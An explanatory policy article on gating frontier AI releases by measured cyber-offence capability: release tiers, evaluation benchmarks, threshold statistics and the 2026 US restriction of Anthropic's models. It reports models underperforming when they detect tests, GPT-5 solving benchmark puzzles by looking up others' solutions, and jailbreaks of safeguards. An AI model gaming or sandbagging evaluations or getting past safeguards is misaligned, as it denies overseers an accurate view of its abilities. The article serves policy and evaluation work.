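# Gating the release of frontier AI models by cyber-offence capability, and the precedents from encryption, hacking tools and pathogen research

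## What does it mean to gate the release of an AI model?

A release gate is a rule that makes the release of an AI model, or wider access to it, depend on a condition. In the gates the United States began to build in 2026, the condition concerns cyber-offence capability, meaning how well a model can find software flaws, exploit them and complete an attack, alone or with a person. Such a gate starts to apply at a measured level of capability, called its capability threshold.

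The subject became urgent in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic stated in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human specialists. Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* that by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview, and the White House, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to vet new models before release.

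Can a government tie a model's release to its measured level of cyber-offence capability? And which rules of this kind still work when that capability is one part of a general-purpose model and other developers soon copy it?

### Models and weights

Training sets a modern AI model's behaviour by adjusting a very large collection of numbers until the model turns inputs, such as questions, into useful outputs. These numbers are the model's parameters, usually called its weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone with the file that contains them and enough computing hardware can run it.

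A general-purpose model uses one set of weights for many kinds of work, so the model that drafts a letter also reads code and looks for errors in it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term about as loosely. This matters when drafting a rule because the frontier moves. A gate on "frontier models" applies to whichever models are most capable at the time, whereas a gate with a fixed capability threshold applies first to the leading developer and then, as others catch up, to nearly all of them.

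The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets users reach the model over the internet. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often call open-weight models "open source", although most of their developers withhold the training data and code. Withholding these does little to restrict access to dangerous capabilities, because the weights alone are enough to use the model.

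### From internal use to download

A developer can keep a model in-house, let anyone download it, or choose one of several options in between. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted these options into six levels of access, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven. The version below keeps the levels that matter for gating a release and adds whether the developer can reverse each one.

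| Step | What people outside the company can do | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing; only staff run the model | Nothing has gone out, barring theft |
| Vetted partners | Chosen organisations send requests to a model on machines that the developer or its cloud provider controls | Yes, partner by partner |
| Public access through an app | Anyone with an account can put questions to the model | Yes |
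| Public access through an API (an interface for other programs) | Anyone can build the model into their own software, and sometimes adapt it with further training | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone can copy, run and alter the model on their own hardware | No |
| Fully open release | The same, with the training data and code as well | No |

The most important division in the table is between the last two rows and the rest. As long as the weights stay on machines the developer controls, the developer can withdraw access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company suspended access for every customer. RUSI, a British defence think tank, observed in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that users abroad learned they could lose a frontier model overnight. But withdrawing access only stops further use, and does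 not retrieve an exploit that a customer has already obtained or answers that a rival has already saved.

Publishing weights is different because developers who do so can neither rescind access to the model nor moderate what people do with it, as the NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, noted in a 2024 report on open weights. Hosting sites can delete the file, but those who have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that has no central owner to order a deletion. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts this irreversibility among the defining features of open-weight risk, since a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are published. The admission carries some weight because one of the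 two partners behind the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself.

An open-weight release cannot be undone, but not everyone can use the model. The largest models need expensive hardware and some expertise to run, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. A takedown may also stop casual attackers, even if it fails to stop determined ones.

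The release options in the upper rows of the table are also less secure than they look. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked within 12 days. Sending weights to vetted partners is riskier still because recipients share files with colleagues, as Solaiman points out. So the "vetted partners" step is reversible only if the partners use the model remotely and never hold a copy. Weights could also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

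A developer can move down the table gradually, which is called staged release. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Staged release gives the developer more time without permanently withholding anything. A developer can also use several rows of the table at once, for different users. Under trusted access, vetted users get a more capable or less filtered model than the public does. In October 2026, Anthropic announced three tiers of this kind for security professionals, with fewer automatic blocks on cyber work.

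### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit or trigger by accident, with harmful results. The definitions collected by NIST, the US standards agency, all roughly match this one. The vulnerability coordinators at CERT/CC define an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. A patch changes the program to remove the weakness.

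A flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a video-decoding library used by many services, shows the difference between a vulnerability and an exploit. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In that table, the number 65,535 means "no slice". Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, so it never reaches that number, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices. One slice then carries the reserved number, and the decoder mistakes a non-existent neighbouring block for a real one, writes to memory it should not touch, and crashes. Human review and millions of automated tests had missed the flaw for 16 years. It is a vulnerability, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

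Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills, and a model may be much better at one than the other. Anthropic had described its model Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but a month later Mythos Preview could both find and exploit them.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers, so called because they have had zero days to repair it. A patch protects only those who install it. It may increase the danger for everyone else, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, call the interval before users install the fix the "patch gap". WannaCry, a destructive malware program, spread in 2017 through a vulnerability that Microsoft had patched 59 days earlier.

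The skill is dual use, meaning it is useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A defender must find a flaw before repairing it, and often has to convince the software's maintainers that it is real, for which a small exploit is the best evidence. An attacker does the same work but doesn't report the flaw. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview gained this ability through general progress in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, not because Anthropic set out to train it for this. They say the same progress made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. If that is right, a developer has no separate attack component to remove before release, and a gate on cyber-offence capability will also hold back the model's legitimate programming ability.

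It is harder to say whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it breaks. When fuzzers first came into large-scale use, people feared that they would help attackers. They did, but they are now a standard part of defence. The Anthropic team expects language models to follow the same course in the long run, after a transition in which attackers could have the advantage. This forecast comes from a company that sells the models. Worry about the transition is the main reason people propose a gate, which might give defenders time to find and patch flaws before the same capability reaches everyone.

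### Safeguards and copies

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving users harmful help it could otherwise give. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that the model gives the help anyway. The developer of a closed model can watch for jailbreaks and repair the safeguards, but a user of an open-weight model can remove the safeguards without a jailbreak by fine-tuning the model, which means giving it a short round of extra training.

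Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, so that the "student" gains part of the "teacher's" capability. Because this requires the teacher's answers but not its weights, public access to a closed model can be enough to copy some of its capability. Other developers may also reach the same level through their own research. In either case, the original developer has a lead time, the interval between a capability first appearing and an equivalent being available to anyone. This lead time looks short for cyber capability. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

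### The five parts of a gate

Anyone designing a release gate has to specify what triggers it, what the test measures, who decides, what follows from the decision, and how the restriction ends. The following example is invented.

Before a developer gives anyone outside the company access to a new model, it must submit the model to a national laboratory. The laboratory switches off the safeguards, gives the model fifty programs with known flaws, and counts how many the model can exploit within a day. The laboratory's director has two weeks to rule. If the count is twenty or more, the developer may offer the model only to vetted defenders, and only over the internet. The restriction ends after six months unless the director renews it, but it ends immediately if a model that scores as high is available for the public to download.

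The gate here applies when anyone outside the company first gets access to the model. The company can still use the model internally for as long as it likes, and the gate does not address theft. A gate at the end of training would cover both internal use and theft. Gating only the publication of weights would cover much less, but publication is the only one of these steps that nobody can reverse.

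The laboratory counts a model's exploits out of fifty, with the safeguards off. This is sensible for an open-weight model, because users can switch the safeguards off too. For a closed model it may be too harsh, and a fairer test would also measure how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. The same model could then pass as an online service but fail as a download. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that developers should be more conservative about the capability level that triggers precautions when a model's weights will be open.

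In the invented example of a gate, a public official decides using a test whose terms are known, whereas the developer itself decided for Mythos Preview. RUSI's complaint about such arrangements is about accountability. It asks who draws the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what the people excluded can do about it.

The consequence can range from a duty to notify the government to an outright ban. The gate in the hypothetical example limits who can use the model and forbids downloads, so defenders can start work while the model can still be withdrawn.

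The end condition is the part of a gate that drafters most easily forget, and it may be the most important when models are copied quickly. A fixed date is simple but arbitrary. Ending the restriction once an equivalent model is freely downloadable seems reasonable, since the gate then protects little. The NTIA likewise recommends judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available. But a gate that opens whenever anyone publishes an equivalent model lets the least cautious developer in the world decide how long it lasts. The NTIA also warns against treating one unsafe open model as a licence for the next, and Bengio and colleagues note that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

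Real rules rarely specify all five parts this clearly. For example, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified test of cyber capability and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The government may then examine such a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. But developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly says that its section on these models may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence, so it gives the government no power to keep a model from the public.

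## Can cyber-offence capability be measured well enough to set a threshold?

The tests of 2026 could separate models that can break into simulated company networks from models that can't. They were much less reliable for deciding whether a model was just above or just below a threshold. How much this matters depends on the kind of test, how many tries the model gets, and whether the rule applies to the model alone or to the model with its safeguards on.

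### From quizzes to simulated networks

The simplest test is a set of security questions that a computer can mark. Such tests are easy to repeat and make models easy to compare, but they measure knowledge, and a model may explain an attack well without being able to carry it out. Published questions also end up in training data, which inflates scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lists this contamination as a weakness of such tests in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It also lists saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer separates them.

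Capture-the-flag puzzles test practical skill. The tester hides a short string of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 96 such tasks, all short and graded from novice to expert. No model could solve an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, it reported 71.4% for that model and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap that The Decoder described as within the margin of error. Mythos Preview's score differed by more than four points between the two AISI reports.

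AISI also converts these results into hours. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. A threshold in hours of expert work would be easy to understand, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows that the tasks are too short to find the limit of the strongest models. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had also timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

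A puzzle also has a solution by design, and the model knows there is something to find. Tests on real software are closer to an attacker's work. ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score counts milestones, from reproducing a crash up to running any code the attacker likes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, used it in July alongside CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hard capture-the-flag puzzles. These are the scores, with standard errors, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

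| Model | ExploitBench, % of milestones | CTF-Archive, % of puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |

The top two models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. A cutoff of 50 on ExploitBench would restrict Mythos Preview but not GPT-5.5, while a cutoff of 68 on CTF-Archive would do the reverse. The ExploitBench gap is far too large to be chance, but the CTF-Archive gap could easily be, so a cutoff there might separate the two models only by luck.

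An average score can also hide the most important result, which is whether a model can complete an exploit. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 32% on ExploitBench in July, more than half of Mythos Preview's score. But it did not reach the last milestone, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 would therefore fall below a threshold based on complete exploits, but might exceed one based on milestones.

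ExploitBench gives the model the flaw, so it tests only exploitation. The security firm Irregular also tests whether models can find flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top tier, Elite. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, though by a small margin. Difficulty for people is evidently a poor guide to difficulty for a model, which is a problem for any threshold defined by what an "expert" could do.

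A real attack involves many steps, so AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to work through to reach a goal. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later saved version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 had done so in 1 of 10 attempts.

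The Last Ones is an easy target in some ways. AISI built in a route through it, nobody defends it, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Finishing it shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once it is inside.

AISI's next large range, Zero Energy, removed some of these weaknesses. It imitates a research company with standard protections and has no planted route. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and must recover the scrambled password of the research division's chief administrator account. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models worked out new techniques during their runs, which AISI had not seen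 on its earlier ranges.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many caveats. No security team was watching, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and the network had no cloud services or real users. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems from the start. The Zero Energy results are therefore good evidence that these models can take over a hardened network from a foothold, weaker evidence that they can break in from outside, and no evidence on whether they can avoid detection.

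All these tests measure a model working alone, whereas a controlled trial measures how much it helps a person. Researchers give one group the model and another ordinary tools, such as a search engine, then compare how both do on the same security tasks. This is the most direct evidence on whether a model lets amateurs do an expert's work. But a trial needs enough participants to give a clear result, and that result depends on who takes part and how well they use the model. Zorz notes that AISI didn't measure how much the Zero Energy models would help a human attacker.

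### The developers' own thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written thresholds into their safety frameworks, but none of the thresholds contains a number. The Frontier Model Forum compared the three frameworks as they stood in January 2026.

OpenAI has two levels. A model is "High" if it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if it can build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Anthropic's threshold is the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples include new chains of zero-day exploits and hard-to-detect intrusions. A model reaches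 Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

OpenAI's wording is the easiest to test, because a cyber range or an exploit benchmark can show whether a model did what it describes. Anthropic's wording covers both models that help people and models that act alone, but whether a model meets it depends heavily on how "significantly" is interpreted. Google DeepMind's wording is the hardest to apply, because expected harm depends on who would use the model, against whom, and how well the victims defend themselves. No test of a model can determine these things.

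The Forum's report finds that most Forum members base their thresholds on the same two dangers. One is a model that lets people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is a model that completes an attack without human involvement. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-day flaws as a major step up in capability. The report says developers should use several tests together because one result is unlikely to be conclusive, but it can't yet specify which combination is enough. There is also no agreement on what counts as "significant" help or a well-protected target.

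This vagueness had practical effects when GPT-6 Astra came out in September. OpenAI announced that the model met its Critical threshold (quoted in Goryachev, 2026). Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests. In December, AISI said that the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's rating. All three may be right, because nobody has defined "hardened". OpenAI still released the model, with stronger safeguards, even though Critical is its top tier. A company can work with a vague threshold because it writes the threshold and decides what follows, but a government that wants to delay someone else's product needs a more precise one.

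### How many tries, and how many tasks

If a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of its attempts, a tester who allows ten attempts has only an 18% chance of seeing a success, and will probably record that the model can't do it. An attacker who can pay for a hundred attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can tell when one has worked, which is usually easy with an exploit. A capability threshold therefore needs to specify a budget, because the same model can fall below the threshold on a small budget and exceed it on a larger one.

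It also matters whether the budget is set in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) or in dollars. A 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A token limit would allow both models the same number of runs, while a dollar limit would allow DeepSeek's model about 70 times as many. The dollar limit is arguably right, since real attackers also have budgets in dollars.

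Small samples cause a different problem. Suppose a model solves five tasks out of ten. The natural estimate of its true success rate is 50%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion (Wilson's) is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with p = 0.5, n = 10 and z = 1.96. This gives a range from about 24% to 76%. If a rule set the line at six successes in ten, a model with a true rate of 60% would slip under it 37% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 40% would reach it 17% of the time. With a hundred tasks, the interval around 50% narrows to roughly 40–60%, which is better but still wide for a decision that might delay a major product.

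Several of the published results are about this small. Only eight of the 70 tasks in AISI's comparison of open and closed models were at expert level. On The Last Ones, 3 successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of 11% to 60%, and 6 in 10 with a rate of 31% to 83%. Those runs alone don't establish that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was better than the older one. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, since the older checkpoint had never finished that range. More runs would narrow these intervals, but they would only measure how reliably a model beats one network. Estimating how it would do on other networks requires testing it on more of them, and they are slow to build.

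Sampling error matters much less when results are lopsided. One model succeeded in all twelve runs, which suggests a true success rate above about 76%, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Almost any cutoff between their scores would have classified both correctly. A regulator should therefore set the cutoff in a wide gap between scores, although new models may soon fill that gap.

### What the model can do and what users can get

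AISI and CAISI measured the capabilities of closed models with the developers' filters switched off. Measuring how easily users can get past those filters requires a separate test.

Safeguard results go out of date quickly. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The published finding therefore applies to the earlier safeguards.

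OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who could retry freely would still have an even chance of getting through in about eight tries, if each try were independent. Developers therefore also watch for suspicious accounts and restrict or ban them.

Whether a model refuses a request can depend more on the wording than on the content. CAISI gave 30 requests, each with a plainly malicious purpose, to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench with no malicious purpose stated, and it refused none. An agency that ran only the first test would have thought the safeguards were strong. Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

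Some way of grading jailbreaks is needed, since nearly every model has some and most do little damage. In June, Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, proposed a scale after a reported jailbreak had led the US government to restrict its model Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker models.
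- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique unlocks.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon a jailbreak could do harm. The Fable 5 jailbreak got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that this was nothing special, because every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. That result would score close to zero for capability gain on the proposed scale.

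The scale would have made that dispute easier to settle, but it needs more work before it can serve as a rule. As published, it has no point values and no method for combining the four scores, so two honest assessors could disagree about a jailbreak that is powerful but hard to find. The scores also change after the assessment, because discoverability jumps when someone posts the technique online and capability gain shrinks as other models catch up. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in a standard under which the Fable 5 jailbreak looked minor, though others can check its claim about the weaker models.

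### Why a low score proves less than a high one

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but models beat it the first time AISI used it. The best ExploitBench score in CAISI's July table was 57%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in OpenAI's own testing. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's annual AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

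A regulator can still use a saturated test to enforce an old threshold, because a model that scores 100% is above any cutoff on that test. But the regulator can't use the same test to set a higher threshold. CAISI partly addresses this with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On its scale, a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of success, so a model that solves a task half the time would solve it 91% of the time if it were 400 points stronger. An agency could replace old tasks with harder ones and keep the threshold at the same number of points, provided enough models had been tested on both. The estimates still depend on the tests behind them. Kimi K3's estimate came from ExploitBench alone and had a much wider margin of error than the others.

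Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do, a problem known as incomplete elicitation. AISI limits most of its short tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates their ability. On its ranges it allows 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. AISI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol might have beaten Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A threshold based on a short test with few tokens would therefore let through models that could do more for a patient attacker than the test showed.

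A model's cyber-offence capability also depends on the software around it, called scaffolding, which lets it run commands, keep notes and check its own work. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model matched the leading models when the user supplied more scaffolding. People keep improving these tools after a release, so a model that tests below the threshold in March may exceed it by June with the same weights. A new test can then lead to limits on a closed model, but it comes too late to restrict an open-weight one.

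A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. This mostly affects low scores on capability tests. A model that takes over a network in twelve out of twelve attempts can't have underperformed by much, but one that fails every time might lack the ability or might have it and not have used it. Low scores on the ranges are even harder to interpret, because AISI can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

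Some errors push scores up. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved puzzles from Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, by searching the web for other people's solutions, and one similar case involving OpenAI's o3. Testers can prevent this by cutting off internet access and reading the transcripts. It is much harder to find an ability that never showed up in the test. A sensible policy would therefore be to restrict a model on the basis of a high score, once checked, but to accept a low score only for a limited time.

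### Secret tests or published ones

Under Executive Order 14409, the US government keeps both its test and its threshold secret. The main argument for secrecy is that published tasks leak into training data, models can look up the answers, and a developer that knows the exact test can train its model to do well on it or to score just under the threshold. A secret test may also use security flaws that the government hasn't disclosed, and publishing the test would reveal them.

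The objection is that outsiders cannot catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already work with the agencies involved, have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that the extra step would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the contracts and staff are already in place.

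The router mistake in Zero Energy shows why outside checks are worthwhile. Because AISI published the mistake, anyone can see that the 12 out of 12 result came from an attacker who started with a foothold. If a classified test contained the same mistake, a developer might learn only that its model was over the threshold. Capacity is another reason for outside checks. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that government testers alone may not keep up with the number of new models. He adds that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time developers give them.

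Outside assessors would catch some errors, but they wouldn't tell developers what the rule is. An agency could publish most of the rule, including the kinds of task, the number of tries, the budget, the margin of error and the cutoff, and keep only the tasks secret. CAISI already does roughly this with the malicious requests it put to GLM-5.2. It keeps the requests private but has published their number, the kinds of attack they cover and how it scores the replies.

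## What happened when the United States restricted releases in 2026?

The US government first restricted a model on 12 June 2026, seven weeks before its classified test of cyber capability was due. Officials and companies settled most of the year's restrictions case by case, in letters, phone calls and closed meetings.

### Mythos Preview and Executive Order 14409

Anthropic imposed the first restriction of the year itself. In April, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, through a programme for defensive security work called Project Glasswing. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the recipients as a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, plus the US government. (The firm's note mistakenly calls the April model Mythos 5, the name of a model that Anthropic released in June.) Outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the April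 model that same month, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

The announcement alarmed Washington. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, later complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington, said he had created a "cyber weapon" and "spiked the cortisol level". AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Sacks also acknowledged some truth in the warning.

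In May, CAISI signed agreements with developers to test their models. SEN-X (2026), a daily AI newsletter, called the agreements a "soft-power version of the EU AI Act" and expected a federal mandate to follow. Anthropic had already been working with US agencies on pre-release tests for nearly two years.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June gave agencies 60 days to set up a more regular process. They had to design the classified test, whose threshold the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, and a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a covered frontier model, give the government early access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next.

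Under the White House text, the early access period of up to 30 days is counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The government would therefore see a model first, then the partners, then the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage may last.

The order's promise not to create a mandatory licence covers only the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. These included the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used ten days after the order.

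### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. A source close to Anthropic said that officials had received several notices before the release and had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

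On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

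The letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell an individual company that it now needs an export licence for a given item. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Export-control specialists doubted that the law he cited covers remote access to a model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

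Lutnick's stated reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. He did not explain what had made this urgent. Sacks offered an explanation in a post the next day, which he presented as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" imposed the control. Sacks said the control should end once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

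Sacks's best argument was that Anthropic was being inconsistent. It had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards made the public version different. Sacks found it "difficult to fathom" how a jailbreak of such a model could fail to be serious (New Kerala, 2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other officials described the control as a last resort after hours of requests. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that a fix or a pause would have avoided the affair.

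Officials also reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. The report relied on unnamed sources, there was no public evidence for it, and Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak.

Anthropic disputed how much the jailbreak revealed. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It also said that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and that Kimi was among the weaker models that reproduced the demonstration exploit. The Kimi result is the most awkward for the government, because Kimi is Chinese and an export control can't keep a capability from China if a Chinese model already has it.

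The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated, and a more determined attacker might have got more out of the same opening. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

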